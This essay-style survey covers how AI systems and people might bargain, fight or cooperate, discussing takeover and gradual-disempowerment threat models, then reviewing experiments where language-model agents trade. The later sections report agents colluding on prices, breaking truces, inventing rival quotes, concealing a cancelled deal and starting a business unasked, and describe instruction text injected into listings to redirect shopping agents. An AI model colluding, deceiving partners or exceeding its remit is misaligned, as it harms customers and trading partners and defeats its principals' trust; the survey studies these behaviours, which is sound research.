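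Hume thought people keep rules about property because the rules are useful to them, and that the rules are useful only where there is some degree of equality. He thought this explained how people treat animals. He added that Europeans had imagined themselves just as superior to the peoples they colonised, and had thrown off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". So the weak can't count on justice or on gentle treatment. Hume's example of women is more hopeful. Men together were strong enough to deny women property, and in many countries did, but women could often win over individual men and gain a share of the rights. A weak group may be safer if the strong are not united against it.

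### What could each side win by fighting?

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100, such as a stretch of land. Fighting would destroy 20, and the winner would get the remaining 80. A is ten times as strong as B. If the chance of winning is proportional to strength, A wins 10 times out of 11 and so expects about 73 from fighting, while B expects about 7. Goldstein uses a model of this kind in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) to ask whether people and AIs with conflicting goals would fight.

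A and B need not fight, because any deal that gives A more than 73 and B more than 7 is better for both than war, but the terms will favor the stronger agent.

| Strength of A to B | A expects from fighting | B expects from fighting | What B could keep in a peaceful deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 10 to 1 | 73 | 7 | 7 to 27 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 80 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 20 |

These figures don't depend on who owned the land at the start. If B owned all of it, a selfish A that was ten times stronger could demand 73, and B would do better to agree than to fight. If A already owned 80, it would have no reason to threaten B, because it could expect only 73 from a war. The risk of war is therefore greatest when one side could seize much more than it owns. AI agents currently own nothing, so the gap between what they own and what they could seize will widen if they grow stronger.

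The model also assumes that fighting causes large losses. Goldstein accepts that the model wouldn't apply to systems dramatically stronger than humanity, just as it doesn't apply to people who step on anthills, because the losses from fighting shrink as the gap in strength grows. A commenter on *Will AI and humanity go to war*, the forum post that introduced his paper, remarked that working out how ants might negotiate with us looks like a small part of the ants' survival problem.

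### When is a trading partner worth more than its land?

A has another reason for peace if B produces something A wants. Suppose B's land is worth 100 to A and seizing it would cost 20, so theft would bring A 80. If trading with B brings A 6 a year, the trade is worth 120 today at an interest rate of 5 per cent, and A does better to leave B alone. But if copies of A's software can do B's work almost as cheaply, so that trading with B brings only 0.6 a year, the trade is worth just 12 and A does better to take the land. Copying can therefore make theft more attractive as well as lower wages.

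Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, made a similar point in a 2024 essay against people who expect comparative advantage to protect humanity. He argued that Ricardo's theorem doesn't show that the stronger side gains more by trading than by taking what the other has, and that comparative advantage didn't keep horses from being slaughtered after cars arrived.

Yudkowsky also argued that a superintelligence wouldn't spare the Earth just because the Earth is so small. Our planet receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, and the owner won't send you $77 just because he wouldn't miss it.

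He is right about the theorem, but the argument about sunlight is less decisive. Rich people do give small sums to strangers, and an AI that cared about us even slightly might leave us a little sunlight. In that case, its concern for us would protect us, and trade would have little to do with it.

Even a weak side can sometimes force a stronger one to use a lot of resources to take from it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied how people choose between producing goods and seizing them, and showed in "The Paradox of Power" (1991) that the poor can do surprisingly well. In a simple version of his model, A has 100 units of resources and B has 10. Each divides its resources between production and fighting. They then split their total output in proportion to how much each put into fighting.

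B spends all 10 on fighting because it could produce so little anyway. A's best reply is to spend about 23, which leaves it 77 for production. A ends up with about 54 and B with about 23, more than twice what B could have produced in peace.

The result depends on how decisive superior force is. If each side's share is proportional to the cube of what it puts into fighting, A gets about 71 and B gets 7. Good defences make force less decisive. Attacks on software could be very decisive, because one flaw may give an attacker access to every computer that runs the same program, though this would also endanger an army of identical agents.

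### Why can't a growing power promise restraint?

War wastes resources, so both sides should prefer to agree on roughly the division that fighting would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway.

Two sides may fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win a fight. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. If fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, no deal can satisfy both sides once their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125 per cent. Japan couldn't easily correct the Russians' mistake, because they would have had no reason to believe a mere claim of strength, and explaining the war plan might have ruined it.

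Goldstein expects people and AIs to disagree about who would win a war more often than human enemies do. People and AIs have no past war with each other to learn from, and nobody knows how to convert a score on an AI test into a chance of victory. Some people may assume that AI systems will always be obedient tools, and so think humans can't lose. An AI that had found a way into a country's power grid also couldn't prove it without helping engineers fix the weakness it had used.

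Fearon's other explanation, which he calls a commitment problem, applies even if both sides know exactly how strong they are. A deal would leave both better off than war, but at least one side would have reason to break it later. This happens when one side is growing stronger.

Imagine that people and AIs divide a prize worth 100 in this decade and another worth 100 in the next. People are ten times stronger now, but the AIs will be ten times stronger in the next decade. A war now would settle both decades and destroy a fifth of each prize, so people expect 160 × 10/11, or about 145, from attacking at once. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 100 now and 27 later, or 127 in total, so they would attack even if the AIs offered them this decade's entire prize.

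A promise could prevent this war only if people trusted the AIs to keep it. If the AIs left people 50 in the next decade, people would get 150 in total, and the AIs would get 50 instead of the roughly 15 they could expect from a war. But once the AIs were stronger, they could demand 73 instead of 50. People know this in advance, so they have no reason to accept the promise.

Repeated dealing may not help either. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can threaten to retaliate after he is dead, however long they expect to be neighbours. In the model, if two equal sides each have more than a 62.5 per cent chance of winning by striking first, both expect more than 50 from a surprise attack, so no division of the prize will stop them both.

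Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the same mechanism underlies such surprise attacks, wars against a rising rival, and disputes over things that affect future power. Goldstein gives the AI off-switch as an example of the last. An AI that lets people install one becomes weaker in every later negotiation, so even a compromise about it shifts power. A right for AIs to improve themselves would shift power toward them. Goldstein suggests capping how fast AI capabilities improve and measuring those capabilities better.

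The problem could also become easier to solve. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that AIs might develop ways to let others verify their commitments, for instance with tools that reveal what happens inside a model. This would probably help AIs trust each other before it helped people trust them, because people would need to understand the evidence or rely on another AI to check it.

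Goldstein also cites later work in which Fearon argues that rational sides may be able to avoid war if power shifts continuously, without sudden jumps. Avoiding war would not necessarily protect the weaker side, though. People could give up a little each year, each time because conceding was better for them than fighting, until the AIs had nearly everything.

### Should people prefer lawful AIs to AIs that share their values?

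People who can't overpower AIs might still rely on the rules that AIs keep among themselves. Robin Hanson has argued since 2009 that we should care more about whether AIs obey the law than about whether they share our values. He thought both his students and the experts at a workshop had missed this point. When he asked his students what kind of robots they would like, most seemed to want weak, short-lived ones without independent values. The experts would accept powerful robots, but thought it very important that the robots have the right values.

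He imagines someone who has to leave their country and choose another. They would want to live among people who will pay for their skills, sell them things cheaply and not rob them. They wouldn't look for a country where people are short and sickly, or choose one from a survey of national values. The same goes for choosing immigrants. If immigrants pay for what they want, their neighbours needn't care much what it is.

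While AIs are about as capable as people, Hanson thinks we should want them to be productive and law-abiding, and to accept the same way of settling disputes as we do. Once they are far more capable, people will be more like retirees choosing a country to live in, who have little work to offer and care mostly that the locals respect their property. If the AIs deal with us under the same law that keeps the peace among themselves, Hanson thinks people could live comfortably on their savings for a very long time, even in a society they found strange.

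Hanson developed the idea in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned of disaster if a powerful AI had the wrong values. Hanson thinks people fear robots for the same reasons they fear foreigners. Our ancestors had good reason to fear strangers, but trade, law and treaties now let us live with people very unlike us. Rich newcomers may outbid us for scarce things, but this is less of a problem if their tastes differ from ours, since someone who loves mountains won't bid for a house by the sea. Unlike horses, which couldn't earn their keep after cars arrived, people can save and own property.

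Hanson takes the possibility of war and theft seriously. He argues that people have reduced both over the last few centuries mainly by learning to make commitments and monitor each other, and that empathy for distant strangers contributed little. He wants people and robots to live mixed together under the same institutions, so that many alliances include both.

The comparison with a retiree leaves out some of what protects her. Her own government may object if the locals rob her. The locals also have a selfish reason to protect the old, because they expect to grow old themselves, whereas no AI expects to become human. A population of human retirees would also own a great deal and be able to defend very little of it, and in the bargaining model that tempts a stronger side to take it.

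#### When would indifferent AIs keep the law?

Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research group AI Impacts, at first found Hanson's claim unlikely but partly changed her mind. She had been thinking of one powerful AI and one person, where the AI gains by stealing once the person's property is worth more than the person's future work plus the cost of stealing it. A society of many AIs is different because the AIs also have to worry about each other.

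In Grace's account, law is a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. The strong leave the weak alone because a still stronger majority would punish them. She asked what keeps that majority from deciding to rob the weak itself, and found two reasons that would apply to any selfish agents:

- Plotters have to recruit a majority before anyone reports them, and everyone they approach risks punishment for joining or even for keeping quiet.
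- A majority that robs one minority sets a precedent, and many of its members could be in the next minority.

The precedent can protect people even if they own very little. Suppose that ten equally strong groups of AIs own 99 per cent of everything and people own the rest. If the groups robbed people and shared the proceeds, each would become about 1 per cent richer. If the robbery raised a group's chance of later losing everything by more than 1 percentage point, that group would do better to leave people alone.

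Grace knew that human societies have other protections. Most people wouldn't rob a helpless minority even if they could do it safely, and many go along with what everyone else does. She suggested looking at criminals, hated minorities and some foreigners to see how much law achieves without sympathy. Others often treat these groups terribly, but she thought they usually still fare much better than they would without law. She hadn't studied this in detail.

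Grace saw two dangers. If a few agents hold most of the power, they can plot together far more easily than millions can. And if society has one obvious dividing line, those on one side can rob everyone on the other without setting a precedent for robbing anyone on their own side. In the example with ten groups, the added risk to each group might then be close to zero. The line between humans and machines is very obvious. Grace therefore hoped for many kinds of AIs and human-machine mixtures, with trade and friendship between them, and thought separate laws for people and AIs would be terrible.

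Copying makes both dangers worse. A million copies of one model might all decide to rob people without communicating, so a plot might not require recruiting anyone. If ten developers' models did most of the world's work, that would also be much closer to Grace's scenario with a few powerful agents than to the one with millions of agents.

In "AGI Ruin" (2022), Yudkowsky argued that twenty superintelligences with different goals would have an obvious way to cooperate with one another and not with humanity. They might verify each other's intentions by reading code, which people couldn't do reliably. But the twenty would still have to agree on whom to protect, and the weakest might want to include agents much weaker than itself, for fear of being excluded after them. The more certain it was that no one would be excluded after people, the less reason it would have to protect them.

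#### Are shared values worth more than law?

Grace agreed that in principle an AI that wanted what we want would be far better for us than one that only traded with us. Buying things from the world economy is pleasant, but it would be much better if everyone in that economy wanted above all to please you. She still expected law to matter more in practice, because it is hard to tell what a more intelligent being values. If you can't predict how an AI would pursue your good, you can't easily tell from its behaviour whether it is doing so, but it is easier to see whether it has broken a simple rule.

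We already rely on enforceable rules for companies because their values are hard to check. Customers who want cheap red paint can't tell whether the manufacturer cares about clean rivers as much as they do, but an inspector can measure what comes out of the pipe. The programmer who builds an AI might know its values better than customers know a manufacturer's, but everyone else has to trust the programmer. Grace made an exception for an AI that quickly becomes stronger than everyone else combined. Nobody could make it obey a rule, so its values would matter most.

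The choice between law and values is partly false, because obeying the law when nobody can enforce it is itself a value. If engineers can reliably make an AI law-abiding, they can probably also make it averse to violence or mildly fond of people. If they can't, the law Hanson relies on has to depend on the AIs' fear of one another.

A more basic objection is that AIs might not need the rule of law. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (University of Oxford, 2024), a lecture abstract, argues that general rules are valuable because of human weaknesses. People can process only so much information, favour their friends and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limits have less reason to value the rule of law.

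Grace's account partly withstands this objection, since an agent with a perfect memory can still fear robbery. But human law often protects people whom nobody in particular wanted to protect, because a simple rule such as "don't steal" is easier to apply than a list of exceptions. AIs that could handle a million exceptions might write a law that protected exactly those who could threaten them.

### Sutton's argument for succession

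Sutton himself expects AIs to end up with most of the power. In his interview with Patel, he gave the argument in four steps:

1. Humanity has no government or shared view that decides how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will inevitably gain resources and power.

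He concludes that AIs or people enhanced by AI will succeed today's humanity. He accepts that this could turn out well or badly, but encourages people to be proud of it. In his view, the universe produced stars, then planets, then life, and is now producing beings that other beings designed. He thinks we can choose whether to see AIs as our offspring or as strangers.

Trade can benefit both parties and still leave one of them with almost everything, if that party's wealth grows much faster. Suppose that people start with 99 per cent of the world's wealth and AIs with 1 per cent, and that people's wealth grows by 3 per cent a year and the AIs' by 15 per cent. The AIs catch up after about 42 years. After a century, people are 19 times as rich as they were at the start, but own less than 0.2 per cent of the world's wealth. This could happen without any theft, even if every exchange benefited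 both sides.

Decentralised cooperation is safest when no party can take what it wants, but according to the fourth step, some parties will become able to do so. If Sutton is right about who gains power, the people in the example keep their 19-fold wealth only as long as the AIs obey a law that people can't enforce. His account of institutions that punish cheats doesn't explain who would punish the strongest agents. He could answer, as Grace does, that the AIs would punish one another, but that would require many AIs of similar strength, which the argument for succession doesn't guarantee.

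The fourth step is the least certain. Intelligence helps people gain power, but the cleverest people don't run most countries, and what anyone can own depends on laws. Sutton told Patel that most people already have no influence over who controls atomic bombs or governments. He meant this to make succession less alarming, but it also shows that power depends on more than intelligence. The first step is partly a choice, since it would be less true if governments agreed to limit AI. Sutton argues against such limits.

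Patel accepted the four steps but didn't share the comfort Sutton took in them. He said that calling AIs our descendants wouldn't settle the matter, because we would object to handing power to a generation of Nazis even though they were human. He suggested giving AIs robust values such as honesty, as parents do with children. Sutton asked whether there are any values everybody can agree on, and warned against feeling entitled to control the future. But he agreed that change should be voluntary, calling this "a very important point". It is hard to see how succession could be both voluntary and inevitable, unless people happen to want it.

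### Could people lose influence without any theft?

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes how an economy might stop serving people even if every deal in it were legal. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and at the end of the supply chain a mother drives her child to football.

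The company then replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots because this is more profitable. An automated fund buys its shares. Its customers become automated lorries that carry materials between other automated companies. The economy still grows, but hardly any of the growth benefits anyone.

In the simplest case, one company uses steel to make mining robots and another uses mining robots to make steel. Each sells to the other, and together they could fill the universe with steel and robots that nobody wants.

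Alexander raised the best objection. Someone founded the first company to sell things to people, and later companies serve that one. The last shareholder should also be a person, however many funds own each other. A rich eccentric could pay for a pointless loop of companies, but most people wouldn't. People could therefore lose control only by accident, for example if each company in a long chain slightly misread what the next one wanted. If each company preserved 99 per cent of the purpose it received, 37 per cent of the original would be left after 100 companies.

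One of Alexander's readers added that billions of human consumers make the economy slow to change, and that AIs can take it over only as fast as people put them in charge. Alexander also hoped that intelligent companies might establish a rule of law among themselves to protect growth, though he declined to guess what that would mean for humans. He didn't expect this future, because he thought a superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory before companies could build an economy around it.

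His last-shareholder argument shows that people could keep legal ownership, but not that anyone would have to go on respecting it.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. More importantly, these systems have always needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. That need is easy to overlook because nobody has seen what happens without it. This case is broader than one that requires accidents, a sudden jump in AI capabilities or AIs that conspire to seize power.

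Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the United States, and they can spend mainly because they earn. If AI shrinks their earnings, companies have less reason to make what people want. A firm that insists on human oversight loses business to a firm that doesn't. Governments have educated their citizens and given them rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and protected by AI police needs neither. Harmful ideologies have been able to spread only if enough of their followers stayed alive, but this limit disappears if AIs can spread them to each other.

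In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are richer than ever but direct less and less of the economy, like the people in the growth example who own 0.2 per cent. In the more severe one, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford to live. Hanson's retiree would face the same risk if her savings grew more slowly than her rent, even if everybody obeyed the law.

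People could vote to redistribute wealth or to keep certain jobs human. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the different systems weaken each other's defences, since companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence voters and politicians. They also argue that making each AI do what its designer intends wouldn't be enough. A loyal agent that runs a firm will still dismiss the staff if the firm's survival depends on it. But loyal agents could also warn their owners about what was happening and help them organise, and if everyone had one, governments might find it harder to ignore people.

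Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios portray people as far too passive. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops that make the problem worse but none that would slow it. In real societies, people notice what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. They also act on what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. Jedlička thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause a major social upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before the AI arrives. AI adoption could then slow, reverse or differ greatly between countries.

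He is probably right that people won't give up their influence without a struggle, though Kulveit and colleagues do discuss why resistance might fail. Its success depends largely on timing, because strikes and mutinies are powerful while companies need workers and governments need soldiers. If people wait until AIs can do both jobs, they will have lost the two threats that most often made the powerful bargain with them. They still have those threats if they act early, but they also have the strongest reason to attack before the balance shifts.

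## How have AI agents behaved when they traded with one another?

Since 2025, researchers have let language models shop, haggle, hire one another and run competing businesses. The models mostly manage to trade, but they differ widely in how well they bargain. When several of them sell the same thing, some soon agree to keep prices high. Nobody has yet seen how an agent that no one can overpower would treat its trading partners.

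### Finding a restaurant and hiring help

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built, where some agents shop for customers and others represent restaurants or building contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. If a customer wants empanadas and free parking, for example, their agent searches a directory, writes to businesses, receives offers and pays for one. The researchers value an order at twice its average price if it includes everything the customer asked for, and at zero otherwise. An agent that pays $10 for an order with an average price of $10 therefore gains $10 for its customer if the order meets both requests, and loses $10 if there is no free parking.

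When the directory listed only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. Using an ordinary keyword search, the agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still did better than a shopper who knew every menu and price but not which businesses had parking.

When the agents' search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Depending on the model and the market, the agents also took the first offer 60 to 100 per cent of the time instead of waiting to compare, so a restaurant could gain more by answering faster than by improving its food.

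Some businesses invented awards and reviews in their descriptions, or included text disguised as an instruction to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored nearly all of this, but GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the dishonest business. Dishonest businesses had no reputation to lose, because nobody in this market remembered earlier deals or expected later ones.

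*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) studies a labour market in which 25 agents hire one another for tasks such as editing documents and analysing data. Between them, the agents use five models and have five skills. For each task, other agents bid a price, and the agent with the task chooses one of them. The worker is guaranteed only half the agreed price. The employer inspects the work and decides whether to pay the rest. The market records what the employer paid, so the agents have a history. Every six rounds, the market removes the poorest agent and copies the richest.

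When agents traded, each completed task produced 1.58 times as much value, after subtracting computing costs, as when they did their own tasks. Wealth also ended up more equal.

Employers underpaid for only 14 per cent of adequate work, although an employer that cared only about the present deal would never pay more than half. Some of that underpayment was probably bad judgement, since employers could hardly tell mediocre work from poor work. Agents also hired their own past employers far more often than chance would predict. Agents that had paid in full tended to end up richer. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that reputation worked, but richer agents may also have found it easier to pay.

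In another version of the experiment, the market replaced agents six times as fast, and both wealth and the quality of work fell. This fits the theory of repeated dealing, in which traders who expect fewer future deals have less reason to be honest. But faster replacement also disrupts a market in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

Liu and colleagues also told agents which company's model they were dealing with. Trade between different model families fell sharply, and neither the work nor the agents' wealth improved. This probably matters for proposals to give every agent an identifier, because an identifier that reveals the model could make cheats easier to trace but also split the market by developer.

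The agents in this market had to trade because the rules didn't let them do their own tasks. They ran on small, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, and stopped after 24 rounds.

### People with weaker agents get worse deals

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude sell their unwanted belongings to one another. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude first interviewed each employee for a few minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, and at what price. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees, who later brought in the goods. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one in which an agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

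Anthropic secretly ran the same market three more times without exchanging the goods. In two of the four runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for a given item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference was about a fifth of the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

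The people with Haiku didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals almost exactly as fair as the people with Opus did. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be chance. This is understandable, because the owner of the bike never learns what another agent would have charged for it.

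Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices to begin with. Better instructions therefore probably can't compensate for a weak agent.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had earlier found a similar gap between models in *The Automated but Risky Game*. They had a buyer agent and a seller agent negotiate over real consumer products. Different models got significantly different results for their users. Some also made plain mistakes, such as spending more than their budget or accepting an unreasonable price.

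None of this required cheating, since both sides can gain from a deal even if the stronger agent gets most of the benefit. In Anthropic's market, the person with the weaker agent lost a few dollars to a colleague. The stakes would be higher if a landlord's agent negotiated rents with a thousand tenants who could afford only weaker agents. Anthropic notes that its participants were volunteers and that its market was not especially competitive.

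### From generous shopkeeper to price-fixer

An earlier experiment suggested that Claude was too kind for business. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, put Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money. Customers talked Claude into discounts, and it offered 25 per cent off to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When someone offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, Claude only promised to keep the request in mind.

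Anthropic later gave the shopkeeper better tools and a boss, which was another instance of Claude. The shop began to make money, but Anthropic gave the boss little of the credit. The boss approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, as one would expect if copies share their weaknesses. The Wall Street Journal tried a similar pair of agents in its newsroom in December 2025. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the newsroom's shopkeeper spent its $1,000 on things like wine, a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

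Companies have nevertheless kept giving agents shops to run. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven real vending machines run by agents, and *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that AI-run shops and cafés followed within a year.

Andon Labs also simulates vending businesses. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with suppliers who may try to exploit it. In a competitive version called Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other. Competition would normally push prices down.

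In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got competing agents to agree on prices. The price of bottled water rose to $3, which Claude described as a success: "My pricing coordination worked!"

Later models differed, and the better-behaved ones didn't always earn the most. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that the model joined cartels less often than its predecessors and, unlike them, deceived no one, but it also made less money. In the five runs that Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers, only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Before going ahead, Fable 5 wrote, "It's technically collusion, which is risky, but the payoff could be significant".

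#### The $2.15 agreement

In July 2026, Andon Labs had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 compete in a vending simulation. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that the models wrote to one another under pseudonyms. All three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch, as quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

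Sol had a clear incentive to undercut the other sellers. Suppose that 300 customers a day buy from whoever is cheapest. At the agreed price, each seller serves 100 of them and makes $65 a day. If Sol charges a cent less, it serves all 300 and makes $192 a day until the others respond.

The cartel's problem is the one that any two traders face when either could cheat. If n sellers share the profit equally, one that undercuts the rest gets nearly n times its usual profit for a day and then, if a price war follows, almost nothing. Keeping the agreement pays only if a seller's discount factor from one day to the next satisfies

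δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

This is two-thirds for three sellers and 0.9 for ten. A cartel therefore gets harder to hold together as it grows, provided its members decide separately.

Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, against two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 also invented rival quotes to get better terms from suppliers. It noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and dividing up products.

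TechFeed adds that Opus 5 once cancelled an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week. Opus 5 also started a wholesale business without being asked and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

The test pushes agents towards ruthlessness. *Andon Labs*, a summary of how Anthropic uses the company's tests, describes instructions that threaten underperforming agents with shutdown. But the instructions alone can't explain the results, since GPT-5.5 refused every cartel in the same runs where Fable 5 proposed them.

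The models may also suspect that the drinks aren't real. TechFeed reports that Lukas Petersson, the head of Andon Labs, doesn't find this reassuring, because nobody has established that AI models can reliably tell a simulation from a real business the way people can tell a video game from real life. Anthropic had reported low rates of deception for Opus 5 in its own tests days before Andon Labs published these results.

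### Programs that collude without talking

Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed in "Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion" (2020) that much simpler programs can keep prices high without any messages, so a court would have no email proposing a price floor to use as evidence. Their programs used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each began by trying prices at random and gradually learned which earned the most, given the prices both sellers had charged in the previous round. Nobody told the programs to cooperate or that they had a rival.

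In the main experiment, two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. Ordinary competition would lead to a price of about 1.47, while a monopoly that owned both products would charge about 1.92. The table shows what each seller earns per round from every 100 potential customers, calculated from the experiment's economic model.

| | This seller's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | 22 | 22 |
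| Both charge the monopoly price | 34 | 34 |
| This seller cuts its price to 1.66, rival stays at 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

If any price cut leads to permanent competition, high prices can last when the discount factor δ is at least (41 − 34)/(41 − 22), or about 0.4. The programs had a discount factor of 0.95, so collusion was possible, but they still had to learn it.

When Calvano and colleagues had two pricing programs compete in a simulated market, the programs usually colluded. They ended up with 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made over competing sellers. To learn why prices stayed high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both gradually returned to their old prices. This punishment usually made the first cut unprofitable. With more sellers the programs colluded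 less, but even four of them kept over half of the extra profit.

The programs' cooperation harmed their customers, even though it had all the features one might hope for in decentralised cooperation. Two agents with separate goals found an arrangement that benefited both. They punished cheating, forgave it after a while and needed no central authority. But if both sellers in this model move from the competitive price to the monopoly price, their customers lose about $1.70 for every dollar the sellers gain, because some stop buying and the rest pay more.

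#### Does this happen outside the laboratory?

The main objection is that the programs learned very slowly. They needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle on a strategy. A shop that changed its prices once a day would take more than 2,300 years, though a company could train its program in a simulation first. Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn tested that possibility in "Robust Algorithmic Collusion" (2022). When trained programs faced new rivals, collusion consistently broke down, because each program had adapted to the particular rival it trained with. But collusion survived when the researchers restricted the strategies that programs could learn, so companies that coordinated the design of their software could still collude.

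German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, provide some evidence from a real market. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed only with each other, profit margins didn't rise if one adopted the software, but rose by more than a quarter if both did. The researchers had to infer adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices, so this is good evidence but not conclusive.

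Language models have raised prices above the competitive level in far fewer than 850,000 rounds. In "Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models" (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer gave GPT-4 the same kind of pricing task. Two agents set prices for 300 rounds. They were told to make as much long-run profit as possible, and their instructions didn't mention collusion. Prices rose well above the competitive level.

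Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. Agents reminded that a lower price usually sells more set lower prices, though still above the competitive level. Agents warned against undermining profitability set prices close to a monopoly's. In their written plans, the agents aimed to avoid a price war. A shop owner could give the second set of instructions without intending to collude and still end up in an arrangement much like a cartel.

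Later work suggests that such collusion is real but fragile. Jussi Keppo and colleagues (2026), in "On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion", found that pairs of similar language models kept prices about 22 per cent above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10 per cent when one agent was more patient than the other, and to 7 per cent when one had more data. Adding competitors also broke up the collusion, but a difference in model size didn't, because one agent then tended to follow the other's prices. If many shops used the same model with the same instructions, as seems quite likely, they would lack the differences that lowered prices in these experiments.

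Kushal Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had language models sell goods in a simulated auction market and found that sellers colluded more when they could message each other directly. Models differed in how readily they colluded, and pressure from a superior and oversight also affected their behaviour.

American law generally punishes sellers for agreeing to fix prices, but not for merely watching a rival's prices and reacting to them. The agents in the $2.15 case made such an agreement, while Calvano's programs left customers just as badly off without one.

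Making each agent more loyal to its owner wouldn't help here, since the owner profits from the high prices. The Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), a research plan by the psychologist Sydney Levine and the economic psychologist Michael Muthukrishna, makes the broader point that agents can serve their users faithfully and still strike deals that harm everyone else.

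When members of a cartel cheat one another, customers benefit, though Sol's cheating saved them only a cent a bottle. Anything that helps agents keep their promises, such as a good memory or the ability to read a partner's code, is therefore useful in a labour market but harmful when sellers are supposed to compete, so someone outside the deal has to decide which promises the agents may keep.

### Sharing a lake

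In other experiments, agents share a resource that they can deplete. The best known is GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in "Cooperate or Collapse" (2024). In one of its three scenarios, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, and the fish they leave double, up to that limit. They can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If they each take 15, the remaining 25 tons grow to only 50, which is less than the 75 they would need to repeat the catch.

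Most of the 15 models that Piatti and colleagues tested emptied the lake. Even the best model kept the resource going for the full year in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Agents did better when they could talk to one another, which matches Ostrom's findings about people. They also did much better when the researchers asked them to consider what would happen if everyone took as much as they did. Many failures came from not working out these consequences, which may have been a bigger problem than greed.

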